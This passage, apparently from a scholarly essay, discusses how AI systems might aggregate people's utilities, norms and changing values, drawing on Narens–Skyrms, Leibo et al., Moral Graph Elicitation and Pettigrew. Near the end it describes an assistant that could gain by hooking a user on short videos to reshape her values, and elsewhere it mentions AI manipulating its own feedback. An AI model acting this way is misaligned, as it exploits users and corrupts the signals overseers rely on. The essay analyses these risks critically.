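- On Susanne's scale, Adam's loss is 0.76 and hers is 0.7, so Adam minds more than Susanne.
- By Eve and Susanne's own agreement, Eve's loss is 0.6 and Susanne's is 0.7, so Susanne minds more than Eve.

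None of the three minds least. If they all talk together, they can resolve the inconsistency by keeping Adam and Eve's agreement and deciding only how to convert Susanne's utilities to their shared scale. Let k be the number that multiplies Susanne's utilities to convert them to Adam's. Adam's utilities are halved to convert them to Eve's, so Susanne's are multiplied by k/2. (Narens and Skyrms print 2k, which applies the conversion between Adam and Eve backwards.) Susanne's agreement with Adam implies that k = 1/2, while her agreement with Eve implies that k = 2/3. If all three state an opinion about k and repeatedly revise it by averaging everyone's opinions, giving each person some weight, their opinions will converge.

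The problem is harder if all three arrive at once. The conversion between Eve and Susanne then has six candidate values. Two are Eve's and Susanne's own opinions, and four come from converting through Adam, since there are two opinions about each step. The other two pairs also have six values each. The three ranges of disagreement form the sides of a box, and the earlier proof applies to the longest side, provided that whoever holds an extreme opinion keeps moving towards the average. The same argument works for any finite number of people. Narens and Skyrms expect the practical difficulty in large groups to be finding out everybody's constants.

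### Do people mistake conventions for facts?

Adam and Eve may well believe that they have discovered how much Eve minds the dishes. Narens and Luce suspected that people generally deceive themselves in this way, and proposed a test using three people who have reached agreement in pairs but have never all interacted together. If the agreements reflect facts, any two of them should predict the third. The constants should multiply, so that constants of 2 and 2 in two agreements predict 4 in the third, and the comparisons should never form a cycle. Narens and Luce expected real trios to fail the test. They cited the common experience of introducing two people we know well, expecting them to get on, and seeing them clash.

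Thirty-five years later, Narens and Skyrms wrote that the problem was finding such data, and suggested that their dynamics could guide experiments to produce it. Nobody appears to have run the test, and it would be less decisive than it sounds. If a trio agreed on 2, 2 and 3, at least one of those agreements wouldn't match the facts. But that wouldn't show that there are no facts, because three people can also contradict one another about the heights of trees. A trio whose agreements were consistent might only have grown up with the same conventions.

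Narens and Skyrms (2020), in *The Pursuit of Happiness*, develop the view that there is no fact to discover about how one person's utility compares with another's, and that of the possible conventions "none is truer than another". Bykvist and Gustafsson (2023), reviewing the book, reply that some comparisons are plainly true. If one person loves Marmite and another hates it, the first wants it more. Some comparisons of differences follow too. If you like Marmite and are neutral about margarine, while I hate Marmite and like margarine as much as you like Marmite, then the choice between them makes more difference to me than to you. They add that the book gives no argument for treating every comparison as a convention.

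I think this objection refutes the claim that everything is convention, but it doesn't determine an exchange rate. It relies on facts about liking and hating that a ranking of gambles leaves out. Those facts might rule out a constant of 100 for Adam and Eve but still allow both 2 and 3, and the choice of dishes depends on which one we use.

Other critics hope to make more comparisons possible. Browning and Veit (2021) argue in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?* that humans are similar enough in anatomy and evolutionary history for there to be facts about whose pleasure is more intense. Schulz (2025) warns in *Intraspecific economics* that culture shapes human minds so much that belonging to one species doesn't guarantee similar scales, but he concludes that comparisons may sometimes be possible once the evolutionary argument accounts for culture and technology. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018)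 argue that real consumer choices contain information, missing from the textbook model, that would allow comparisons in principle. Luce himself came to think there was a "natural solution" for at least some people. In *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people* (2010), he derives it from a richer theory of gambles, which leaves out people who are neutral about risk. Gandjour (2024), however, argues in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* that several recent models, like Harsanyi's, can't compare the strength of people's preferences.

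Even if a brain scan showed that Eve's displeasure was twice as intense as Adam's, someone would still have to decide whether intensity of displeasure should settle who washes up. Adam might care about the dishes for reasons that have little to do with how washing them feels.

### Stubbornness, power and people outside the agreement

An AI could learn a couple's convention by watching how they settle disagreements. There would then be a ground truth about which constant they use, even if there were none about whose loss is really larger. The theorem guarantees only agreement, so it doesn't show that an AI should adopt that constant.

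Suppose Adam strategically backs away by 1/8 of the gap each time they talk, while Eve, who wants peace, closes 5/8 of it. The gap halves every round, so the theorem applies, and they converge on 0.25, a better deal for Adam than he originally asked for. If he backed away faster than Eve approached, the gap would grow, and Narens and Skyrms expect "a divorce in the Garden of Eden". Eve can protect herself by yielding only as much as Adam does. They then meet at 2.5, where their losses are equal and they may as well take turns. But Adam can still lie at the start. If he opens with 0.1 instead of 1, matching concessions lead to 2.05, so Eve washes. Millions of people would have the same incentive to lie to an AI that collected their constants.

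People also yield for reasons other than good will. If Eve has nowhere else to live, she may give way quickly. The model takes her speed as given, so it doesn't distinguish an agreement she reached out of fear from one she reached by listening. Narens and Skyrms think it more productive to treat these comparisons as social contracts than as a way to carry out a moral imperative, and they point out that such contracts can leave people better off by helping them act together. Browning and Veit report that Narens and Skyrms's book gives interpersonal comparisons "a moral status rather than a factual one". Eve can therefore still call a constant of 0.25 unfair, but she has to use her own standard of fairness because the dynamics don't include one.

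An agreement on how to compare utilities can also leave out people it affects. Two people who could rob a bank with little risk of getting caught might fully agree on how to compare their utilities, and agree to rob it. The theorem covers any finite number of people, so the bank's customers could be included. But someone has to decide who counts as a member of the group, and some of those a decision affects, such as animals and people not yet born, can't state a constant or negotiate over it.

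Conventions also don't tend to get better. If Adam and Eve both start out believing that women don't mind housework, and both put the constant at 0.1, they have no gap to discuss. A change in their circumstances or a complaint from a friend could reopen the question, but they might then settle on something worse as easily as something fairer. An AI would need a standard that neither the couple's preferences nor their agreement provides to prefer one result to the other.

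### Fixed rules instead of haggling

Another result of Harsanyi's shows that an AI acting for a group can hardly avoid having exchange rates between people's utilities. If its choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and it favours any change that helps someone and harms nobody, then it must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but a fixed rule could supply them without negotiation. The same need for a common scale arises between one person's past and present values, and between rival hypotheses about what she wants.

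The simplest rule gives each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. This makes Adam and Eve's constant 1, so Eve washes up. The rule treats everyone alike in one respect, but it assumes that everyone's range matters equally. It also makes the answer depend on options that nobody is considering. If Eve learns of a chore bad enough to double her range, the dishes fall from 0.2 of her range to 0.1, although she minds them as much as before. The rule also rewards exaggeration, because people do best by reporting 1 for every outcome above a threshold they choose and 0 for every outcome below it.

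A second rule discourages such misreporting by scaling each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Someone who reports only zeros and ones increases the variance, so the scaling shrinks all her numbers. If everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, no one gains by misreporting. But people seldom agree on this, and the scale still depends on which outcomes are listed.

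Bargaining solutions avoid exchange rates by starting from the disagreement point, which is what each person would get if negotiations failed. John Nash's solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two people's gains over that point. Multiplying one person's utility function by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice of unit doesn't affect which outcome is picked. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. Suppose Adam and Eve have two dollars to share, their utilities equal the dollars they receive, Eve can't take more than one, and both get nothing if negotiations fail. Nash's solution gives each a dollar. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives Adam $1.33 and Eve 67 cents, because his maximum possible gain is twice hers.

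The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both sensitive to threats. Suppose Adam and Eve can divide a dollar, but lose it if they can't agree. Nash's solution gives each of them 50 cents. Now suppose Adam can also destroy $20 of Eve's savings without losing anything himself, and would do so if they didn't agree. Any agreement then counts as saving Eve $20, and Nash's solution gives Adam the whole dollar. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives him about 95 cents. One could exclude such threats from the disagreement point, but this requires a view about which threats people may make.

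Narens and Skyrms's book also considers multiplying utilities instead of adding them as a general way to rank outcomes for a group. Bykvist and Gustafsson show that this can go against everybody's interests. Suppose Alice and Bob can either have a utility of 6 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives them 9 each or 1 each. The certain option has a product of 36 and the gamble has an average product of (81 + 1)/2 = 41, so the rule favours the gamble, even though it gives each of them an expected utility of only 5.

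Choosing the option with the highest product of expected utilities avoids this result, but it can leave both people worse off than they could have been. Suppose Alice and Bob must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives one of them 9 and the other 1, so each expects 5 and the product is 25. In the second, tails gives Alice 2 and Bob 10, while heads lets them choose between 4 for Alice with 6 for Bob, and 10 for Alice with 2 for Bob. On heads they would choose 4 and 6, because the product is 24 rather than 20. The second toss therefore gives Alice an expected 3 and Bob an expected 8, a product of 24, so they take the first. If they had taken the second and chosen 10 and 2 on heads, both would have been better off whichever way the coin landed.

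Rules that add utilities don't have this defect, but they need weights. Adam can work out in advance that zero-to-one scaling would leave Eve with the washing-up, so he has a reason to propose it and she has a reason to refuse. They would then bargain over the rule, and whoever conceded less would again avoid the washing-up.

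## Social norms as the target for an AI

Many couples avoid this kind of bargaining by following a rule, such as "whoever cooks doesn't wash up." The rule settles who does the dishes without anyone comparing utilities, and a household robot could learn it without knowing how much either person minds the chore. Some researchers want AI systems to aim at rules like this one, taking what a community treats as acceptable as the target without assuming that a utility function underlies it.

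### How a situation calls up a norm

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give a detailed account of how such rules work. In their model, people decide what to do by answering three questions:

- What kind of situation is this?
- What kind of person am I?
- What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

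Answering the last question means predicting from remembered examples, much as a language model continues a text, and doesn't require working out how good the result would be.

Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have done so before. Suppose a woman's memories were edited so that everyone she has ever heard say "hello" said "duck duck duck" instead. If she then greets people that way, "hello" was a convention. The formal definition requires that the old greeting become less likely than it was before the edit and less likely than the new one, and that the new greeting become more likely as the share of edited memories grows.

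Approval and disapproval, which the theory calls sanctions, can make people do things they would otherwise avoid. A norm exists when people across a society, including strangers, approve or disapprove of the same behaviour by convention. The offender need not hear the disapproval. Someone who tells her friends that the president behaved appallingly is teaching them how presidents should behave. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that norms tend to last and that newcomers tend to adopt them, because each act of disapproval discourages the behaviour and sets a precedent for disapproving of it again.

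An AI would be one of these newcomers. The same language model might run a comedy-writing app and a technical support app, and the user's choice of app would indicate which jokes are acceptable. A utility function could also take the choice of app into account, but the two approaches differ in what makes an answer correct. On this theory, it is the community's pattern of approval, which an observer can check and can be wrong about.

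To learn that pattern, the AI has to recognise disapproval. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to make them stronger and stronger. The theory assumes that newcomers can read such signals. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. It is fairly modest, since people who share a culture seldom disagree about whether a remark was a rebuke.

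What people say can also mislead an AI about their preferences. Suppose half a community ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. People usually mention only their favourite, so the AI gets data about A and C but none about B, the obvious compromise.

### Why not look for shared values?

An AI could instead look for values that everyone would share after enough thought. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call the assumption behind such proposals the Axiom of Rational Convergence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025). The axiom holds that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time and information and were free from bias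 and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace without contradiction.

They have three main reasons for dropping it. Real disagreements often survive education, information and time to think. People also can't tell from the inside which of their own rules other cultures share, and they may care just as much about the local ones. Russian dissenters, for example, once accepted persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross. And anyone who claims to know what everybody would agree on may end up forcing it on people who disagree.

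The first two reasons show that an AI can't wait for agreement before it acts, but they don't refute the axiom, which is about ideal conditions that nobody has observed. Leibo and colleagues point out that societies already function without agreement, thanks to courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They therefore recommend giving AI systems more information about their surroundings, letting communities adjust them, having them keep learning from approval and disapproval, and dividing authority over them among users, developers, companies and governments. The first recommendation reduces privacy, since a system that knows who is in the room is collecting personal data.

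*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reaches a related position by criticising expected utility theory. It argues that rational people need not follow the theory, which also doesn't address which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an assistant to write fake bad reviews of a rival. Writing them would satisfy her preferences, but the rival and the diners would hardly agree to a standard that allowed it.

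Negotiated standards can differ from existing norms. If fake reviews were common in the restaurant trade and nobody there objected, an AI that followed the trade's norms would write them. A standard that diners had helped to negotiate could still forbid fake reviews.

### Conventions that nobody designed

AI systems can also develop conventions among themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play the naming game, a standard model of how groups settle on a word. A program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five turns, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

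With each of the four models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, populations settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. In further tests with one of the models, groups of 200 agents also agreed, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

Chance alone didn't determine which letter won. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet all 40 populations settled on M. A test of agents' first choices would have missed the bias, which came from how they responded to failure. After failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore succeeded slightly more often, which led more agents to choose it.

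Ashery and colleagues then took populations that already agreed on one letter and added agents that always gave the other. The table shows what share of the population the added agents had to make up before everyone else switched.

| Model | Populations that settled on M | Share needed to overturn M | Share needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
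| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

The 2% was one agent out of 48, and the 0% means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

These percentages may not carry over to norms that matter, because no agent had a reason to care whether the group said Q or M. But the experiment does show that a convention nobody designed need not be neutral, since quirks of the models decided this one. If AI systems take part in the communities whose norms they learn, they will help to create their own target, so it won't have the independence from the learner that a ground truth needs. Leibo and colleagues anticipate that powerful AI might manipulate the feedback it learns from, and propose building robust, decentralised feedback mechanisms. Decentralisation won't be enough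 by itself, because the naming game had no central authority and one stubborn agent could still change the whole group's convention.

### Asking people which values are wiser

No outcome of the naming game is better than another, but people often think their values have improved. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that averaging people's values would discard this learning. They instead try to capture it with Moral Graph Elicitation.

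Participants first choose a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks what a good reply should take into account. If a participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices she has made and what she paid attention to when making them. It turns her answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" includes signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide someone towards their passions.

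Participants then compare cards. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what mattered in the second or balances it against something else that matters. GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one value to the other, such as from instilling discipline in a child to igniting curiosity, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most of them agree, an arrow from discipline to curiosity is added to the graph.

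Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. Suppose one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to C. B and C each have one arrow pointing at them, but C ranks higher because B passes on the support it received from A. If each value starts with one point and passes on 85% of its total, A scores 1, B scores 1.85 and C scores about 2.57. Ranking values this way assumes that someone who prefers B to A, and hears that others prefer C to B, has a reason to accept C.

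Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and politics. This produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, which they ignored. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among people who had considered an abortion. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are.

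Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and the method scored better on such questions than one in which people voted on written principles. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. These results are good evidence that people accepted how the process had treated them, but they don't show what participants thought of the other 80 or so values, or of a model trained on them.

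One interview shows how the method can fail to record a disagreement. A participant began by calling abortion murder. The chatbot eventually offered her a card about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was about its conversations with her, although the project aimed to build a shared target. She repeated her condition, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The card that others in her part of the graph judged wisest, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasises personal conscience. Neither card includes her claim that abortion is murder, which is central to much of the public dispute.

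Calling one value "wiser" than another may bring back the standard that norms were supposed to replace. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the term needs no ultimate foundation, because people can recognise a particular change as an improvement without a theory of what is good. If "wiser" means only that most participants said so, the graph records a convention, and a different population could produce a different one without either being mistaken. But the definition refers to what was important about the earlier value, which suggests that participants' judgements can be right or wrong.

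The homework example has elements of both. In the story, the parent wanted discipline for the sake of achievement and growth, then realised that curiosity often produces them better. Researchers could test that claim by following children over time, and the majority might turn out to be wrong. It is harder to check whether the parent cared about achievement all along. GPT-4 supplied that part, following instructions to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story about moving from curiosity back to discipline. If participants approved of both moves, the arrows would reflect good writing more than wisdom.

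### Stable but unjust norms

Leibo and colleagues accept that a norm can last for centuries and still be terrible, and give slavery as an example of something people once considered appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer more often than men for tasks that bring little reward, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often when asked. An AI office assistant that learned who usually takes the minutes would ask a woman, and each request would strengthen the precedent. It could not rely on complaints to reveal the problem, because some norms discourage people from complaining. A norm against discussing politics, for example, can hide how unpopular a government is.

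Dissenters can change norms, as the stubborn agents did in the naming game, but determined minorities can spread bad norms as well as good ones. Neither letter in the game was better than the other, so the number of dissenters needed depended on quirks of the models. AI systems that follow the majority could also make reform harder. Suppose people adopt a new norm once a quarter of those they deal with have adopted it. If half of those contacts are AI systems that stick to the old norm, half of the people have to change before the rest will follow.

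Societies also have norms about how to change norms, such as voting, going to court and protesting peacefully. An AI could follow an unjust rule for now but help people challenge it through these channels. Such channels can work, and because American states legalised gay marriage at different times, researchers could show that legalisation itself changed attitudes. But rules about change can be as unjust as the rules they govern. Enslaved people couldn't vote on slavery, and changing a norm about who may vote requires a further norm, which may also need changing. Abram Demski accepts this regress in his account of normativity, in which no level is beyond correction.

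Dividing authority among many communities lets people leave one for another and lets communities learn from each other. It also allows a wider authority to overrule a local one. Leibo and colleagues mention that the federal government enforced desegregation after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. But there, one authority imposed its standard on communities that rejected it. An AI that deferred to local norms would have supported segregation, and one that deferred to federal law would have opposed it, so an AI would have needed a view about which authority should prevail. Leibo and colleagues deny that their approach is relativism, arguing that we can rigorously study how well different institutions manage conflict. But if keeping the peace were the only test, a segregated town with no open conflict would rank above one in the middle of a civil rights campaign.

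A stronger reply is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, instead of what they put up with now. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate such an agreement, using less demanding methods when time or computing power is short. Requiring agreement is meant to stop one party from imposing its view on the others. Slavery fails this test because no enslaved person would have agreed to it on fair terms. Harder cases depend on what counts as fair. An employer and a worker who needs the job might both accept low pay. An AI would have to decide how much of the worker's need to set aside before asking what she would agree to. It can't rely on her workplace's norms to decide this if those norms are what she would be negotiating.

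## Averaging a person's past, present and future values

A job can also change what a person wants. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. She wants some freedom in how she works, and the conservation job offers more of it. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their work, and that police training seems to make recruits value conformity more, so if she joins the police, she will probably come to like the job.

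Suppose Aneri now values life in the police at 3 and life in conservation at 5. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay the same. If she joins the police, she will come to value life in the police at 10 and life in conservation at 1. Conservation is therefore the better choice by her present values, but the police is the better choice by the values she would have as an officer.

Pettigrew proposes that Aneri think of herself as a group made up of her past, present and possible future selves, with her present self deciding on the group's behalf. He rejects the idea that she should pick whatever her future self will like best, because that neglects what she cares about today. She could treat the expected change in her values as evidence if there were a true utility function that her values at different times estimated more or less well, but Pettigrew thinks this requires an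 implausibly strong belief in objective value.

### The rule

The present self begins by listing possible states of the world. Each state specifies what happens and what she would value at each time in her life. She uses her present beliefs to judge how likely each state is if she takes act a, and within each state she averages her selves' utilities:

V(a) = sum over all states s of P(s if a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

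Here U₁(s) is the utility that her earliest self gives to what happens in s, and α₁ is that self's weight. The weights in each state add up to 1. She chooses the act with the highest V.

If Aneri gives her past self no weight and her present self a weight of α, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job is worth 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7. With equal weights for her present and future selves, the police job is worth 6.5. The future officer's low opinion of conservation is not counted, because that officer will never exist if Aneri goes into conservation.

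The rule averages utilities but not beliefs. All of Aneri's selves want true beliefs, and her present beliefs already take account of what her earlier selves learned. On Pettigrew's view, their values have no such shared aim, so a self whose values she ignored would have grounds for complaint.

### Why the average comes before the verdict

Aneri could instead ask each self to rank the options and then combine the rankings. But rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Pettigrew describes three voters who value option a at 10, 4 and 7 and option b at 1, 5 and 3. Three others value a at 5, 1 and 6 and b at 4, 10 and 4. In both groups, the first and third voters prefer a and the second prefers b, so any method that uses only rankings must give both groups the same result. Yet a has the higher average in the first group (7 against 3) and b in the second (6 against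 4).

Another method is to have each self calculate the expected utility of each option, then average the results. Pettigrew objects that people can reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. For example, Isaak and Jeremy are choosing between two restaurants, Silvio's and Thai Garden. Tonight's dishes will be one of two combinations, shown in the table as menus 1 and 2.

| | Chance of menu 1 | Silvio's: utility on menus 1, 2 | Thai Garden: utility on menus 1, 2 | Expected utility: Silvio's, Thai Garden |
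|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaak | 10% | 3, 2 | 10, 1 | 2.1, 1.9 |
| Jeremy | 90% | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3.7, 2.9 |
| Average of beliefs and utilities | 50% | 3.5, 1.5 | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 4 |

Both men prefer Silvio's, so any average of their evaluations favours it. But if they average their beliefs and their utilities separately, Thai Garden wins. Pettigrew accepts this result and compares it to a case in which two historians have each found one of two documents that together prove a controversial theory. Each thinks the other has probably found nothing, so both consider the theory unlikely. Pooling their evidence would prove the theory, even though the average of their opinions would still rate it unlikely.

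The comparison makes the rule look slightly better than it is. The historians' documents establish something that neither historian knew, whereas averaging Isaak's and Jeremy's beliefs produces a probability of 50%, which neither of them accepts. Still, the comparison explains why Pettigrew is willing to overrule a unanimous verdict.

He chooses a weighted average because it stays close to the values it combines. Suppose three people value the cinema at 3, 8 and 6 and darts at 6, 9 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be perverse, because changing the 1 to a 4 brings it nearer to all three people's values. More generally, for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to everyone's values in straight-line distance. This argument doesn't determine the weights.

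### Putting different selves on one scale

Aneri's 3 and 10 must be on the same scale. Adam and Eve needed only a common unit, but Aneri also needs a common zero, because her choice affects which selves will exist. If we subtract 4 from all the future officer's utilities, the officer's preferences stay the same, but with equal weights the police job's average falls from 6.5 to 4.5, below that of conservation.

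Pettigrew rejects zero-to-one scaling because, as with Adam and Eve, it makes the answer depend on options that nobody is considering. Aneri also cannot assume that an ordinary pleasure such as ice cream is worth the same to her before and after her attitude to police work changes. She values ice cream as part of a whole life, and her values for whole lives change with that attitude.

His own solution is to match intervals. Suppose Aneri now values unemployment at 1, police life at 3, conservation work at 5 and running her own farm at 12. She judges that joining the police would raise her value for police life by as much as the present gap between conservation and the farm, which is 7, so the future officer values police life at 10. She also judges that her value for conservation would fall by the present gap between conservation and unemployment, which is 4, so the officer values conservation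 at 1. Two such judgements fix both the zero and the unit of the officer's scale.

Pettigrew thinks people can make these comparisons because he regards the strength of a desire as a real psychological quantity. It affects how disappointed someone is when she doesn't get what she wants, and how much she will risk to get it. His theory therefore keeps a ground truth about what each self wants, and drops only the idea that one self has the correct values. But Aneri must make the comparison before she has been an officer, and even afterwards she would have to rely on memory.

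### How much each self should count

The weights can decide the outcome even when everyone agrees about the utilities. Suppose a woman can save 15% or 10% of her income for retirement, and her selves value the two plans as follows.

| | Future self | Present self | Past self | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
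| Save 10% | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.67 | 6 |

Saving 10% has the highest average when all three selves have equal weight, but saving 15% does when the future self has half the weight. If the past and present selves share the remaining weight equally, the top option changes from 10% to 15% when the future self's weight reaches about 37%.

Pettigrew offers considerations, rather than a formula, for setting the weights. These considerations develop the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected. Selves can be connected because one made sacrifices for the other, because they share memories and beliefs, or because they have similar values.

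Pettigrew thinks that past selves' sacrifices can give them a claim on a person's present decisions. In one example, Blandine spent years practising and studying for a career in music while her friends went out. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Her earlier work helped her win a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she should give her past selves' wishes some weight when friends invite her to join a band.

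To prevent moral blackmail, he adds that giving something up in the hope of being repaid is an investment and creates no such debt. Blandine's younger self therefore has a claim if she studied so that she could later choose freely, but not if she was investing in becoming a musician, which is surely more common. Oddly, the past selves who cared most about music may have the least say.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone's values have changed at all. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is dying and wants to call a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still has his old values and that terror is interfering with how he acts on them. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after standing for days before Michelangelo's *Pietà*. When she is later fatally injured in a car accident, she too calls for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values really have changed. An AI that saw only the two requests would face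 the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, that the same behaviour can come from new values or from old values and a mistake.

Weighting future selves by shared memories and beliefs usually favours the near future, because a person has more in common with herself next week than with herself in thirty years. This works poorly for pensions, where the most obvious reason to give the retired self a large weight is that she will have to live on the money, regardless of how much she resembles her younger self.

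Weights based on closeness also shift as time passes, which can lead a person to accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Suppose someone is due 100 grams of chocolate on Friday and 100 on Saturday. On Monday both days seem far off, and she values a gram on Saturday as much as 0.9 grams on Friday. She accepts a swap to 55 grams on Friday and 160 on Saturday, which she values at 199 instead of 190. By Thursday, Friday feels much closer, and she values a gram on Saturday only as much as half a gram on Friday. She now accepts a swap to 95 grams on Friday and 90 on Saturday, which she values at 140 instead of 135. She ends up with less chocolate on both days than she was originally due.

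An AI that followed her weights from day to day would make both trades for her. Keeping the weights constant would prevent this, but Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do so is to make them equal, which could leave people feeling alienated from their own decisions. He concludes that being vulnerable to such losses doesn't make a person irrational. He may be right about people, but his conclusion is less reassuring for an AI, because other people can offer it trades that lead to these losses.

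### How finely to describe an outcome

Pettigrew acknowledges a technical defect in the rule, which is that its advice can depend on how much detail the states contain. Suppose a woman can order a coat that will arrive next year. The tailor will make it blue or green, whichever is in fashion this season, and she thinks each equally likely. She knows that by next year she will be tired of this season's colour, so her future self will give 0 to a coat in that colour and 10 to a coat in the other.

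Her present self values either coat at 4, and both selves value having no coat at 3. Just before she opens the parcel, her future self knows which colour she likes, but she hasn't noticed what this implies about the tailor's choice, so she still thinks each colour equally likely.

- If the states say only "she has a coat", the future self values that at (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The average with the present self's 4 is 4.5, which beats 3, so she should order the coat.
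- If the states also specify its colour, the future self gives 0 to the coat that is actually in the parcel, whichever it is. The average is 2, so she shouldn't order it.

The broad description uses the future self's mistaken hopes about the coat, and the detailed one uses her opinion of the coat she gets, though neither self has changed her mind between the two calculations.

Pettigrew's remedy is to describe states in enough detail that adding more wouldn't change any self's utility. The coat's colour matters to the future self, so the description must include it, and the woman shouldn't order the coat. This seems the right answer, although both selves would have voted to order it.

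The remedy requires the present self to know everything that any of her possible selves might care about. If an AI applied the rule but left out one of these details, it could reach the opposite conclusion, with no sign in its calculation that anything was missing.

### Experiences that nobody can preview

Some future values may be unknowable in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences, such as becoming a parent, are transformative, meaning that a person can't know what they are like until she has had them. She therefore can't know beforehand how much she will value them, and seems unable to choose rationally whether to have them.

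Pettigrew replies that she can treat her future utility as another uncertain fact. Suppose 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% value it at 3 and 30% value it at −12. If she knows nothing else about how she would react, she can use these shares as probabilities. Parenthood then has an expected utility of 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8 for her, and she should decline it if childlessness is worth 0.

Paul objects that a person who decides in this way hands her life over to "Big Data" and no longer makes the choice as her own. Pettigrew answers that she consults the figures as evidence about her own values and does not let other people's values replace them. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that a rational decision should rest on probabilistic beliefs that amount to knowledge, but Pettigrew thinks this standard is too high.

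His reply to Paul is convincing as far as evidence goes, but it faces a difficulty that also arose in the dishes example. The figures come from other people, so to use another parent's −12, the woman has to know what it would be on her own scale. Matching intervals helps each parent compare her life before and after having children, but it doesn't put different parents on one scale.

### When an AI can change what people value

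Aneri can partly choose her future values by choosing a career. Pettigrew shows that equal weights can then lead to terrible choices. Suppose a woman lives in an oppressive society, which her past and present selves value at 2. She could campaign for a freer society, which all her selves would value at 4, or adapt so thoroughly that her future self values the oppressive one at 9. Campaigning averages 4 and adapting averages (2 + 2 + 9)/3 = 4.33, so she should adapt under equal weights.

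An AI that both learns from people and influences them has the same incentive on a larger scale. For example, an assistant might be able to leave a user's habits alone, encourage her to learn the piano, or get her hooked on an endless stream of short videos. She now thinks piano practice sounds dull and the videos sound like a waste of time, but she would come to value either.

| What the assistant does | Value to the user now | Value to the user she becomes |
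|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 5 | 5 |
| Encourages the piano | 4 | 8 |
| Hooks her on videos | 1 | 10 |

What the assistant should do depends on whose values its objective uses:

- **Her present values** favour leaving her alone. The assistant has no reason to manipulate her, but it also won't help her to develop a new interest.
- **Her later values** favour the videos, and the assistant gains by making her as easy to please as possible.
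- **The values she would have had without its influence** favour leaving her alone, since in this example they would have stayed the same.
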